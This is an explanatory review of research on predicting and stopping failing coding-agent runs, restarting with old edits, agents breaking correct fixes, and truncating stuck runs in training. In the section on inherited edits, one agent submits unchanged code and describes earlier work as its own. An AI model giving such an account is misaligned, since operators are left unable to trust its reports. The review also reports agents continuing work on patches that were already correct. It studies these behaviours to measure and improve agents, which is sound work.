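The monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, about 1/45 the size of the agent. It reads the issue description, the agent's last eight steps (reasoning, commands and results) and the latest step that changed the code. It doesn't need the agent's token probabilities or internal activity, so it also works with closed models that expose only their text.

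The monitor was trained mainly on whether each run ended up passing the project's tests. This label is crude because it marks every step of a failed run as failed, even the sensible ones. The researchers therefore also replayed each run's commands and tested the code after each edit. If a correct fix should make four failing tests pass and the edits so far had fixed three, the monitor learned to estimate progress at 0.75. It also learned to score successful runs above failed runs on the same issue at a similar stage.

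The progress signal helped mainly when few false alarms were allowed. With another agent, Qwen3.5-9B, the signal raised the share of failing runs caught from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but lowered it from 72.2% to 70.3% at a 25% false-alarm rate.

The software combines the monitor's failure score, its progress estimate and the step number into one probability of failure. It never raises an alarm in the first 20 steps, and later alarms require a set number of high scores. The operator chooses a false-alarm budget, the largest share of good runs the monitor may stop, and the software picks the settings that catch the most failing runs within that budget. Of the 500 test runs by Qwen3.6-27B, 333 succeeded when left alone, so a 5% budget allowed 16 mistaken stops. Within that budget, the monitor caught 51 of the 167 failing runs.

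Wang and colleagues fitted these settings to the monitor's scores on the test issues themselves, so it isn't surprising that the false-alarm rates were close to the budgets. A check that kept the issues separate gave nearly the same settings, but all the issues came from the same benchmark.

### Savings compared with a step limit

A much simpler rule is to stop any run that exceeds a set number of steps. This works fairly well because failing runs tend to be longer, and late steps use more tokens because the model rereads a growing history. The table compares FailFast with this rule, both with a 5% budget. The same monitor, trained on Qwen3.6-27B's runs, was applied to all four agents.

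| Agent | Failing runs caught, FailFast | Failing runs caught, step count | Tokens saved, FailFast | Tokens saved, step count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 20.8% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 17.8% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

FailFast saved more than a step-counting rule did with every agent, but the step-counting rule achieved 56% to 75% of FailFast's saving without using a model. With Qwen3.5-9B, both rules caught the same share of failing runs, and FailFast saved more because it caught them sooner.

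Part of FailFast's signal is how hard the issue is. For Qwen3.5-9B, a version without the agent's recent steps as input caught 39.0% of failing runs at the 5% budget, against 39.8% for the full version. For Qwen3.6-27B the gap was larger, 22.8% against 30.5%. Wang and colleagues do not report how well the monitor separates attempts at the same issue. Srinivasan and colleagues adapted it without the progress signal, and their version did no better than chance at separating such attempts after 20,000 tokens.

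### Restarting with the old edits

RestartSmart gives the new agent the original code, a fresh limit of 100 steps and none of the old conversation. Wang and colleagues had noticed that long written summaries made the new agent stick to the old one's faulty reasoning, so they passed on only the old agent's edits.

The new agent receives the earlier agent's edits as a patch that has not yet been applied. It can inspect, apply or remove the patch with a single command. It also receives a note that an earlier attempt was stopped because it seemed unlikely to finish, and that the edits may be right, incomplete or wrong. The note includes instructions to reproduce the bug first, then apply the patch and check whether the bug goes away. The patch omits any files the earlier agent created, so a fix that needs a new file would be incomplete.

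For these tests, each agent had a monitor trained on its own runs.

| Agent (success alone) | False-alarm budget | Success, cold restart | Success, with old edits | Extra tokens, cold restart | Extra tokens, with old edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B (48.2%) | 10% | 50.8% | 52.2% | 12.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (48.2%) | 25% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (66.6%) | 10% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 17.8% | 30.3% |
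| Qwen3.6-27B (66.6%) | 25% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Gemma4-31B (62.2%) | 10% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemma4-31B (62.2%) | 25% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 36.9% |

Cold restarts did better here than in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, probably because each new attempt got a full token allowance instead of only the tokens the previous attempt hadn't used.

For Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% budget, the percentages imply that the monitor stopped 194 of the 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

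| After the restart | Cold restart | With old edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing runs rescued, of 114 | 23 (20.2%) | 33 (28.9%) |
| Good runs lost, of 80 | 22 (27.5%) | 7 (8.8%) |
| Net change in successes | +1 | +26 |

Passing on the edits produced 25 more successes than a cold restart. Fifteen of those were good runs that a cold restart would have lost, so the edits helped mainly by reducing the harm from false alarms. The looser budget worked for this agent because most of the good runs it stopped still succeeded, which made it practical to stop many more failing runs.

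Weaker agents got less from the edits. With Qwen3.5-9B at the 10% budget, 11 of the 24 good runs that the monitor stopped still ended in failure. The advantage over a cold restart was not statistically significant for Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma4-31B alone, but it was when Wang and colleagues pooled all three agents.

An older method, SWE-PRM, was also tested. It uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to send the agent corrections while it works. The success rate rose by 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 3.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B, but neither change was statistically significant.

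### Waiting for the edits to settle

After the alarm, RestartSmart lets the old agent continue to its next edit, and then until it has gone five steps without editing again. It then takes the patch. An agent stopped in the middle of a repair may have changed a function but not the code that calls it, and a partial patch like that can be worse than no patch.

At the 25% budget, Qwen3.6-27B lost 15 of the 80 good runs the monitor stopped (18.8%) with an immediate cut, and 7 with the wait. At the 10% budget, the wait raised success only from 69.6% to 69.8%, a difference of one run in 500.

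Part of this benefit may come from giving the old run extra steps. If that run was a good one, the extra steps partly make up for the false alarm, because the old agent has time to write its fix and the new agent only has to recognise that the patch works. They also use up much of what the early stop had saved, and Wang and colleagues blame them for the gap between 18.2% extra tokens for a cold restart and 43.8% with the edits. *Termination Lag* (2026) points out that later edits can destroy a correct fix, so the latest version is not always the best one to keep.

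### Is the gain worth the tokens?

The 5.2-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6 points, but that interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the 500 test runs were independent. The runs were five attempts at each of 100 issues, and attempts at the same issue tend to succeed or fail together. The 33 rescued runs could have come from as few as seven issues. All the tests also used one benchmark and one kind of agent software.

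Qwen3.6-27B used 43.8% more tokens to solve 7.8% more issues, so each additional solution took between five and six times as many tokens as an average one.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether using the same tokens for extra independent attempts would have worked better, but their figures allow a rough comparison. Stopping the 194 runs saved 49.0% of the usual token total, yet cold restarts brought the total to 18.2% above normal, so the new attempts must have used about 67% of the usual total. If the operator had let the original runs finish, made the same new attempts as well, and always known which of the two patches was right, that would have added 23 successes, or 4.6 points, with 67% more tokens than usual. Restarting with the edits added 5.2 points with 43.8% more.

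So RestartSmart compares well with this alternative, even though real operators can't always pick the right patch. But the two gains differ by only three runs, and there may be better ways to use the tokens, such as giving extra attempts only to issues of medium difficulty. Only a direct test using the same number of tokens for each approach would settle which is better.

### Old edits without a warning

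An agent can also do much worse when it inherits another agent's edits. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents code that an earlier agent had submitted as finished but that still failed hidden tests. Each agent received the original request and the altered code, with no sign that anything was wrong. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from clean code. GPT-6-Sol's rate, for example, fell from 65.6% to 33.5%.

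The agents looked at the old changes and then mostly kept them. None discarded them and started again. In failed runs, 86% to 99% of the old lines survived, and in most of those runs exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The same agents passed most of these tests when they started from clean code. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash ran the project's visible tests, which all passed, and submitted the code without changing any files. Its final message described the old work as its own.

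RestartSmart avoided this problem. Even among the 114 runs that were actually failing, agents given the old edits succeeded more often than agents starting from scratch. The warning and the switched-off patch may explain the difference, since they make the agent decide whether to use the edits. The edits also differed. Li and colleagues chose work that looked finished, with the typical DeepSWE case already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests, while RestartSmart's patches came from unfinished runs, where an agent can more easily see that the work needs attention. Wang and colleagues didn't test a patch that was switched on from the start, or one without a warning, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

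Another option is to drop the edits and keep the investigation that came before them. *PAUSE* (2026) took 223 failed runs, returned each to the point just before the first source code edit, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new repair plan. Agents that resumed from there solved 79 of the tasks. Agents that started over with the same plans solved 81, but made twice as many model calls and used 22% more tokens. Resuming without a new plan solved only nine, so most of the recoveries were due to the new plans.

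### StopLoss and the cost per solved task

An operator who only wants to save money may not restart at all. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, judge a monitor by the total cost of the agent and the monitor, divided by the number of tasks still solved. Compared with running every task to the end, this cost changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

where g is the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the agent's normal costs, and r is the false-alarm rate. The factor is below 1 only if g is larger than m + r, so the savings must exceed the monitoring bill plus the share of successes lost.

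An accurate monitor can easily fail this test. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor in the study, with an AUROC of 0.747 on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stopping runs based on its predictions avoided 16.0% of the agent's costs, but generating the predictions added 44.9%, and the stops lost 4.3% of the successes. As a result, the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

StopLoss uses five small models with 7 billion parameters each, trained only on the final outcomes of runs. They score each run from the step number and the last three actions with their results, starting at step 5 and then every third step. Because a single score above the threshold ends a run, Liang and colleagues took the highest score from each successful calibration run and set the threshold so that at most 5% of those runs exceeded it. They used the same threshold for the tests on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench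 Pro.

| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Good runs kept | Failing runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

The saving in the first row comes from stopping just nine runs, three of them by mistake. The third row has a more serious problem, because the same threshold that stopped 1.0% of good runs on Verified stopped 27.8% on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs are one cause, since each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) gives the example of two checks that each pass 98% of good runs but may together pass only 96%. An operator who moves a monitor to new work should therefore measure its false-alarm rate again, whatever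 budget it was built for.

The measure can show a saving even when the agent solves fewer tasks. In the third row, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 104 tasks instead of 144, but total spending fell by about 45%, which gives a 24% saving per solved task. By the same measure, FailFast's 5% setting would cut Qwen3.6-27B's token cost per solved issue by about 16%, and restarting with the edits at 25% would raise it by a third.

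### Stopping on other signals

Failed work matters more when an agent runs on a laptop, because it drains the battery. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that a failed coding run used about 3% of a large laptop battery. Its monitor checks the run once, at a fixed early step, using the least confident tokens in each step, the length of each step and how much the agent repeats itself. The monitor cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% while losing fewer than 5% of successes. However, it predicted failure no better than chance for a 1.7-billion-parameter agent answering questions.

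Token probabilities may add little once runs get long. Wang and colleagues rebuilt AgentStop to check every step of Qwen3.6-27B's runs, and at the 5% budget it saved 12.5% of tokens, only slightly more than the 11.4% saved by counting steps. In the coding runs of Pham and colleagues, no run that went past step 60 succeeded, so a limit there would not have cut off any successful run.

An operator can also ask the agent whether it can finish within its budget. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the agent predicts that it can't. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings percentages exclude tokens used in successful runs, so they aren't comparable with FailFast's.

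*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a run's progress instead of predicting its outcome. Before the run, a language model drafts several plans for the task, and the software keeps the milestones that most of the plans share. The software stops the run if the agent attempts a forbidden action, scores badly at a milestone, or goes 16 observations without getting closer to the next one. In a replay of recorded runs, these rules would have saved 17.7% of steps on ToolSandbox, a set of simulated phone and office tasks, and 8.4% on 39 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Most of the saving on ToolSandbox came from stopping runs at forbidden actions, which an operator might want to block even in a run that would succeed.

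Shi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how many successful runs would be lost in exchange for the savings. One of their own examples suggests that some would be. An agent asked to set a reminder made four faulty calls before it found the right tool. DynSTEER's low-score rule flagged the run for stopping, but the finished run received full marks on the benchmark.

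## Correct code that an agent later breaks

Coding agents sometimes write a correct fix, keep working, and break it before they submit. Monitors that predict failure aren't built for this case, because the run was going well until the agent broke the fix. Researchers found such runs in 2026 by testing code saved partway through. At most 8% of the runs that reach a correct fix end this way. Much more often, an agent spends a third or more of a successful run on code that already works. Simple rules for stopping earlier usually lose more correct fixes than they save, because an agent can't tell when its work has become unnecessary.

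### Testing every version of the code

A benchmark normally tests only the code an agent submits. For *Termination Lag*, researchers at Pennsylvania State University saved the agent's patch (its changes to the original code) after every step. After the run, they ran the benchmark's official tests on each distinct version. The measurement didn't affect the agent's behaviour, because it didn't change the agent's working files and the agent never saw the results.

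The time to first correct patch is the number of the first step, F, after which the patch passes the official tests. If the run ends at step S, then

termination lag = S − F

If an agent first has a correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 46, its termination lag is 16 steps, or 35% of the run. The table gives median lags for runs that ended with a correct patch.

| Model and benchmark | First correct patch | Termination lag | Lag as share of run |
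| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | step 30 | 16 steps | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | step 34 | 18 steps | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | step 38 | 57 steps | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | step 50 | 56 steps | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, SWE-bench Verified | step 9 | 10 steps | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | step 9 | 6 steps | 36% |

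The share of tokens is probably even higher, since later steps use more tokens. For the two open models in the first four rows, the history grew by another 28% to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

Agents spent most of the extra steps checking their work. After the fix, they spent 48% to 63% of their steps running tests, writing new checks and building the project, and another 15% to 29% reading and searching the code. Further edits to the source code made up only 2% to 6% of the steps, except with a third open model, Seed-OSS, on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where they made up 19%.

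The next table covers every run that reached a correct patch, including those that later lost it.

| Model and benchmark | First edit already correct | Patch stayed correct | Broke, then repaired | Broke, ended wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
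| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 38% | 79% | 17% | 4% |

Agents broke a correct patch fairly often in some settings, but they repaired between 56% and 81% of those breaks before submitting. Some breaks were probably half-finished changes, since an agent reorganising a function may leave it unusable for a step or two.

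### How agents lose a correct fix

For *Coherence Collapse*, a study of agent failures, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 16,758 runs by seven models, using three kinds of agent software, on SWE-bench Verified and a similar benchmark in four programming languages. For each run, they recorded which files the agent opened and which functions it read and edited, then compared these with the reference fix, the change that the project's own developers made.

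Kim and colleagues' most detailed analysis covers 1,607 failed runs with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. In 914 of them, the agent edited at least half of the functions that the reference fix changes but still submitted a wrong patch. They classed 363 of these (39.7%, or 22.6% of all the failures) as coherence collapse, their term for reaching the right code and then overwriting or abandoning the work.

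"The right code" here mostly means the right place in the code. In 266 of the 363 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times without settling on a fix, and these runs count whether or not any of the edits were correct. In one of these runs, GPT-5 was trying to fix how Django reads two-digit years in dates. It edited the correct function twice, using the wrong approach each time. Two more edits failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there. It then abandoned that file and submitted a change to an unrelated one.

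The other 97 runs are closer to what the term suggests. In each, the agent made an edit that contained more than half of the reference fix, and a later edit overwrote or damaged it. When Kim and colleagues compared the earlier edits with the reference fix in more detail, 5 matched it exactly, 25 nearly and 66 partly, and one did not match.

One of the five exact matches came from Qwen3-32B, working on a different Django bug. The fix was to add a length check to a text field only when the field has a maximum length. The agent wrote exactly that at step 34. At step 48 it made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

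Kim and colleagues ran the official tests on the five exact fixes from the records, and all five passed. They say this shows that checkpoints would have recovered the five runs. But they found the right moment in each run by comparing the edits with the reference fix, which an operator doesn't have during live work, and confirmed the result with tests the agent can't see. The experiment therefore shows that a correct version existed, but not that anyone could have recognised it at the time. They also estimate that testing after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

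Five is a very small number out of the 3,500 runs that the seven models made in this part of the study. The count is also strict, because it excludes correct fixes that don't exactly match the developers' version. The figures from *Termination Lag* are a better guide to how often agents lose correct work, since they depend on whether the code passes the tests.

Kim and colleagues also tried an intervention that needs no reference fix. When GPT-5 opened a file that at least three of six other models had also opened on the same task, the software flagged the file as relevant. Success on the 500 tasks rose from 66.0% to 69.0%, with 39 tasks gained and 24 lost, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only about half of the files chosen this way were in the reference fix, and the method requires other models to attempt each task first. Because the intervention doesn't save or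 restore anything, even a real gain would not show whether checkpoints work.

Repeated unsuccessful editing accounted for 10.5% of the 914 failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest, while the loss of a nearly correct fix stayed at 10% to 11% in every quarter. Kim and colleagues conclude that a long history is not the only cause of coherence collapse, which seems right. However, repeated failed edits also make a run longer. The steady 10% to 11% is also a share of failures, so it doesn't measure the risk that each extra step poses to a correct fix.

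### What submitting the first edit would cost

Qwen3-Coder solved 219 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (43.8%). Those were 99% of the runs that reached a correct patch, so about 221 runs reached one and about two of them later broke it. An operator might consider submitting the first edit straight away because it is so often correct, but that would have prevented at most about two failures.

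The first edit was correct in about 181 of the 221 runs (82%). Always submitting the first edit would save at most the two runs that the agent later broke, but would lose the roughly 40 runs (18%) in which the agent corrected a wrong first edit. Success would fall from 43.8% to about 36%.

The loss would be similar for GPT-6 Luna and larger in the other four settings. On SWE-bench Pro, 96% of the Seed-OSS runs that reached a correct patch also ended with one, but only 38% had one after the first edit. First edits are correct less often when tasks are harder or involve more programming languages. Agents most need their later steps on these tasks, so the rule does the most harm there.

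The rule could still look efficient. If it cut 35% of the steps from every Qwen3-Coder run and kept 181 of the 219 successes, the number of steps per solved task would fall by about a fifth, which is a clear improvement by the measure Liang and colleagues used for StopLoss. But the operator would also receive 38 more wrong patches, each submitted as finished work, and someone would have to find them.

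A perfect rule would stop each run at its first correct patch. This would save a median of 35% of the steps in Qwen3-Coder's solved runs without losing any of those solutions, but applying the rule requires the results of the official tests.

### Why an agent keeps checking

SWE-bench checks whether a patch is correct using tests usually written by the developers who fixed the bug. The agent can't see these tests, and in ordinary work nobody has yet written them for a newly reported bug. The agent can run the project's existing tests, which mainly show whether it has broken something that used to work. It can also write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the bug report, they may contain the same misunderstanding as its fix.

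The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on how often such tests pass incorrect patches. Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed tests generated by a language model, 50 failed the hidden tests (22%), as did 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%). Both models are old, but *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate for newer open models. In about 30% of the runs in which an agent's tests passed, the patch at that point failed the hidden tests. Even when Qwen3.6-27B happened to run the test file that contained the hidden tests, 28% of the patches that passed were wrong.

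This is why termination lag is not all waste. Researchers measure it from the first patch that passes the official tests, after which more work can't improve the official result. But the agent has at most its own passing tests to go on, and there is a fair chance that its patch is still wrong. When Qwen3.6-27B worked in SWE-agent, the edits it made after its own tests first passed fixed 24 wrong patches and broke only 3 correct ones.

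In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 18 recent models and found 3,031 successful runs in which the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed. In 97.3% of these runs, the patch already passed the official tests at that point. In the other 83, the patch was still wrong and later work fixed it. Because the study covered only runs that ended in success, these figures leave out every run in which the agent's tests passed, the patch was wrong and the agent never found out.

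Most of the later edits in those runs did not change the fix. Of the 2,939 runs where the patch was already correct and stayed correct, only 208 ended with different source code. In half of the 2,939 runs the agent added or changed tests, documentation or settings, and in the remaining runs its later edits cancelled out.

Some of this work has value that the benchmark doesn't measure. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code and found that tests the agents added or strengthened caught 102 that the official tests missed. They also cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. An agent that stops as soon as its patch would pass those tests may hand over code that still needs work. No study here measures how much of the extra checking makes a patch more acceptable to maintainers.

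Agents do seem too cautious, though. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether to submit its patch when its tests first passed. It chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. The patch was already correct in 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue. A second copy of the model, given only the issue, the patch and the test result, also chose to continue on 160 of 272 correct patches.

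### Stopping early or choosing afterwards

Yang and colleagues replayed about 6,000 recorded runs to see what an operator would gain by stopping each run as soon as the agent's tests passed. They also tried a stricter rule, stopping only after the tests had passed twice with no change to the patch between passes.

| Agent | Cost saved, one pass | Change in success | Cost saved, two passes | Change in success |
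| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 24–31% | −3.9 points at worst | 23% | −1.0 point |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 60% | −5.4 points | 54% | −2.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 19% | +1.7 points | 14% | +0.9 points |

Both rules are much less harmful than submitting the first edit, because they wait for some evidence that the patch works. Whether they help depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues break the effect into three factors:

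change in success = −(share of runs stopped) × (share of those whose patch would have changed later) × (net repair per change)

The net repair per change is the number of wrong patches that later edits fix, minus the number of correct ones they break, divided by the number of patches that change. With the two-pass rule, 88% of the SWE-agent runs stopped early. The patch would have changed later in 40% of those, with a net repair of 0.08, so

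0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028

or a loss of 2.8 points. With mini-SWE-agent, a simpler program that works through shell commands, the same model's later changes were worth nearly as much each (0.07). But it would have changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs, so stopping cost less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a negative net repair of −0.18, which means that its later edits broke more patches than they fixed, and stopping it early raised its success rate.

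An operator can measure the first two factors by watching ordinary runs. The third requires tests that the agent hasn't seen, and it is positive for some models and negative for others, so a stopping rule that helps one agent may harm another. Even for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the one-point loss is uncertain. Yang and colleagues decided in advance to accept a loss of up to two points, but they couldn't rule out a larger one from their 386 new runs.

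Checkpoints avoid this trade-off in principle. If the agent works to the end and the software saves every version of the patch, late repairs are kept and the operator can still return to an earlier version if the agent breaks something. This saves no tokens, because the run is just as long, and a person or a rule has to choose which version to submit.

The share of runs in *Termination Lag* that ended with a broken patch limits how much a perfect choice could add. It would raise the success rate by less than half a percentage point for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, and by about four points, from 48% to 52%, for Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

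A realistic rule for choosing which version to submit gains less. Yang and colleagues tested one that runs after the agent finishes. If the agent changed its patch after its tests last passed, the rule submits the version that passed. This gained at most 0.4 points. Qwen3.8-27B never changed its patch after a passing test, so the rule had nothing to restore. For other agents, the version that passed the agent's tests could be wrong, and restoring it can discard a later fix.

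An early analysis put the gain for Qwen3.6-27B at 1.3 points, but most of that came from a scoring error. The software missed changes that the agent had already staged in Git, so some final patches looked empty and the earlier version seemed better. After a partial correction, the gain fell to 0.3 points. Comparing saved versions of an agent's work is reliable only if each version is complete.

The same problem is more serious when an agent resumes work from a checkpoint. A patch is enough for choosing what to submit, but it records only files under version control, as *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out. It leaves out packages the agent installed, databases it filled and services it started. An agent that resumes from the patch alone, like the restarted agents that received an earlier run's edits, may have to set all of these up again before its tests will run.

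## Cutting bad endings out of training data

When developers train an agent on a run that ends in a long useless stretch, the training can discourage the good steps that came before it. In a 2026 study, cutting off such endings during training improved agents that solve problems by asking questions. Researchers who left runs that hit a length limit out of training got conflicting results, apparently because some of those runs are endless loops and others are nearly finished work.

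### Why an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the length

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation, in which a model learns to predict what an expert did in each situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this works badly on long runs. They start from a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, a run lasts T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert met. The model's expected cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

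T² × ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake. The other comes from the steps after it, because a mistake can take the model into a situation that no expert run contains, where it may keep making mistakes until the end. In self-conditioning, by contrast, the harm comes from the errors in the text the model reads. With ε at 0.1%, a model that never recovers from its first mistake takes about 5 wrong steps on average in a run of 100 steps, and about 19 in a run of 200. If it recovered immediately after every mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

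Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, trains the model on its own situations. The model acts, the expert says what it would have done at each point the model reached, and the model trains again on all the answers collected so far. The extra cost is then roughly

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate in the model's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the square returns.

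DAgger therefore depends on examples of what to do after a mistake. Developers who keep only flawless runs throw those examples away.

### Short imagined runs

Real practice is slow for a robot, so developers sometimes use model-based reinforcement learning. A program learns to predict the result of each action, and the robot trains on runs generated from these predictions. Each prediction starts from the one before, so small errors build up.

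*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation, which keeps imagined runs short. The method starts from a state the agent has really reached, generates k imagined steps from there, and repeats this from many other real states. The agent can therefore practise the end of a 1,000-step task without first imagining the beginning.

They also proved a bound on how far the agent's real score can fall below its score in these branched runs. Apart from a constant factor, it simplifies to

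γ^k × s / (1 − γ)² + k × m / (1 − γ)

Here s measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed since it collected the real states, and m is the prediction error per step under the new behaviour. γ is a number just below 1 by which each reward counts for less than the one a step earlier. The part with s shrinks as k grows, because a longer branch contains more of the new behaviour. The part with m grows, because more of the run is imagined. Adding a step to a branch of k steps lowers the total only if

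m < γ^k × s

With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if m is 90% of s, and 69 steps if m is half of s. If m is as large as s, imagined steps don't help.

An earlier version of the bound assumed that any change in behaviour could add twice its size to the prediction error. Under that assumption, m is always larger than s, so the best length for an imagined run was zero. Janner and colleagues measured the error and found that it grew more slowly, especially when the program had more data to learn from. This gave them a reason to use short imagined runs.

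On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the branches from 1 step to 15 during training. One-step branches kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps were fairly accurate but trained a worse agent, and 500-step branches were too inaccurate to learn from. On a four-legged robot, the method did as well after 300,000 real steps as a standard method did after 3 million.

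Branches can also be cut too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent trained on extremely short branches ignores the future altogether. Janner and colleagues could use single steps because their agent also learned a separate estimate of later rewards. The best branch length may also vary, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts it to how reliable the predictions are at each point.

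### Belief traps

Language-model agents usually practise in an environment that returns the actual results of their actions, but they can still misunderstand those results and lose track of the problem. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, using tasks where the agent has to ask for missing information, such as guessing a hidden number from hints.

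They describe the agent's belief as the probability it gives to each possible answer, and measure its distance from the truth as

distance = −ln(probability given to the right answer)

An agent that gives the right answer a 50% chance is at a distance of 0.69 from the truth, and one that gives it 10% is at 2.30. A belief trap is a set of beliefs that the agent doesn't leave once it enters, and in which the expected distance never falls from one step to the next. In practice, a trapped agent repeats old questions or asks new ones whose answers rule nothing out. Zou and colleagues prove that such traps exist if an agent's errors in updating its belief grow as the belief gets further from the truth.

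A trap wastes steps and can also distort what the agent learns from the steps before it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task and software scores the result. Training then makes each action more or less likely depending on the advantage, which is the difference between the run's score and the expected score.

Suppose an agent starts with an estimated 30% chance of success, and asking a good question raises that to 60%. The agent then gets stuck, asks the same thing twelve times, and fails. If training judges the good question by the final result, its advantage is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and the agent becomes less likely to ask it. If training instead cuts the run where the agent gets stuck and uses the 60% estimate at that point as the result, the advantage is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3.

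Zou and colleagues also say this reversal is guaranteed if the drop in the estimate per trapped step, multiplied by the length of the tail, exceeds the number of steps between the action and the trap. Their own assumptions rule this condition out, because the estimate lies between 0 and 1, so it can't fall by more than 1 in total, and the action comes at least one step before the trap. But their measurements support the general idea. In failed runs, early actions had a higher advantage when the runs were cut, and a lower one when the agents had more turns in which to be stuck.

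### The truncation rule and its results

Nobody can read an agent's belief directly, so the method, called T3, looks for signs that the agent has stopped making progress. It ends a training run when each of the last k steps has failed to narrow down the possible answers by a minimum amount. Each task has its own version of the rule. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on new problems after training with each of three standard reinforcement learning methods, without cuts and with them.

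| Task | When the run ends | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess a number | One guess contradicts earlier hints | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identify hidden logic circuits | Three queries in a row rule out no circuit | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Explain a strange story with yes-or-no questions | Five "unknown" replies in a row | 28.8 → 36.9 | 36.5 → 39.5 | 36.6 → 37.0 |
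| Work out a user's taste in films | The estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Recommend a film | Same rule | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

Cutting helped in all 15 cases, though some gains were very small. It also reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a given reward, by 34% for PPO on the circuit task and by 24% for GSPO on the number task. The largest gain was 41 points, on film recommendation. Part of that gain came from avoiding the harm done by GSPO without cuts, which had lowered the model's score from 27.7% before training to 14.7%.

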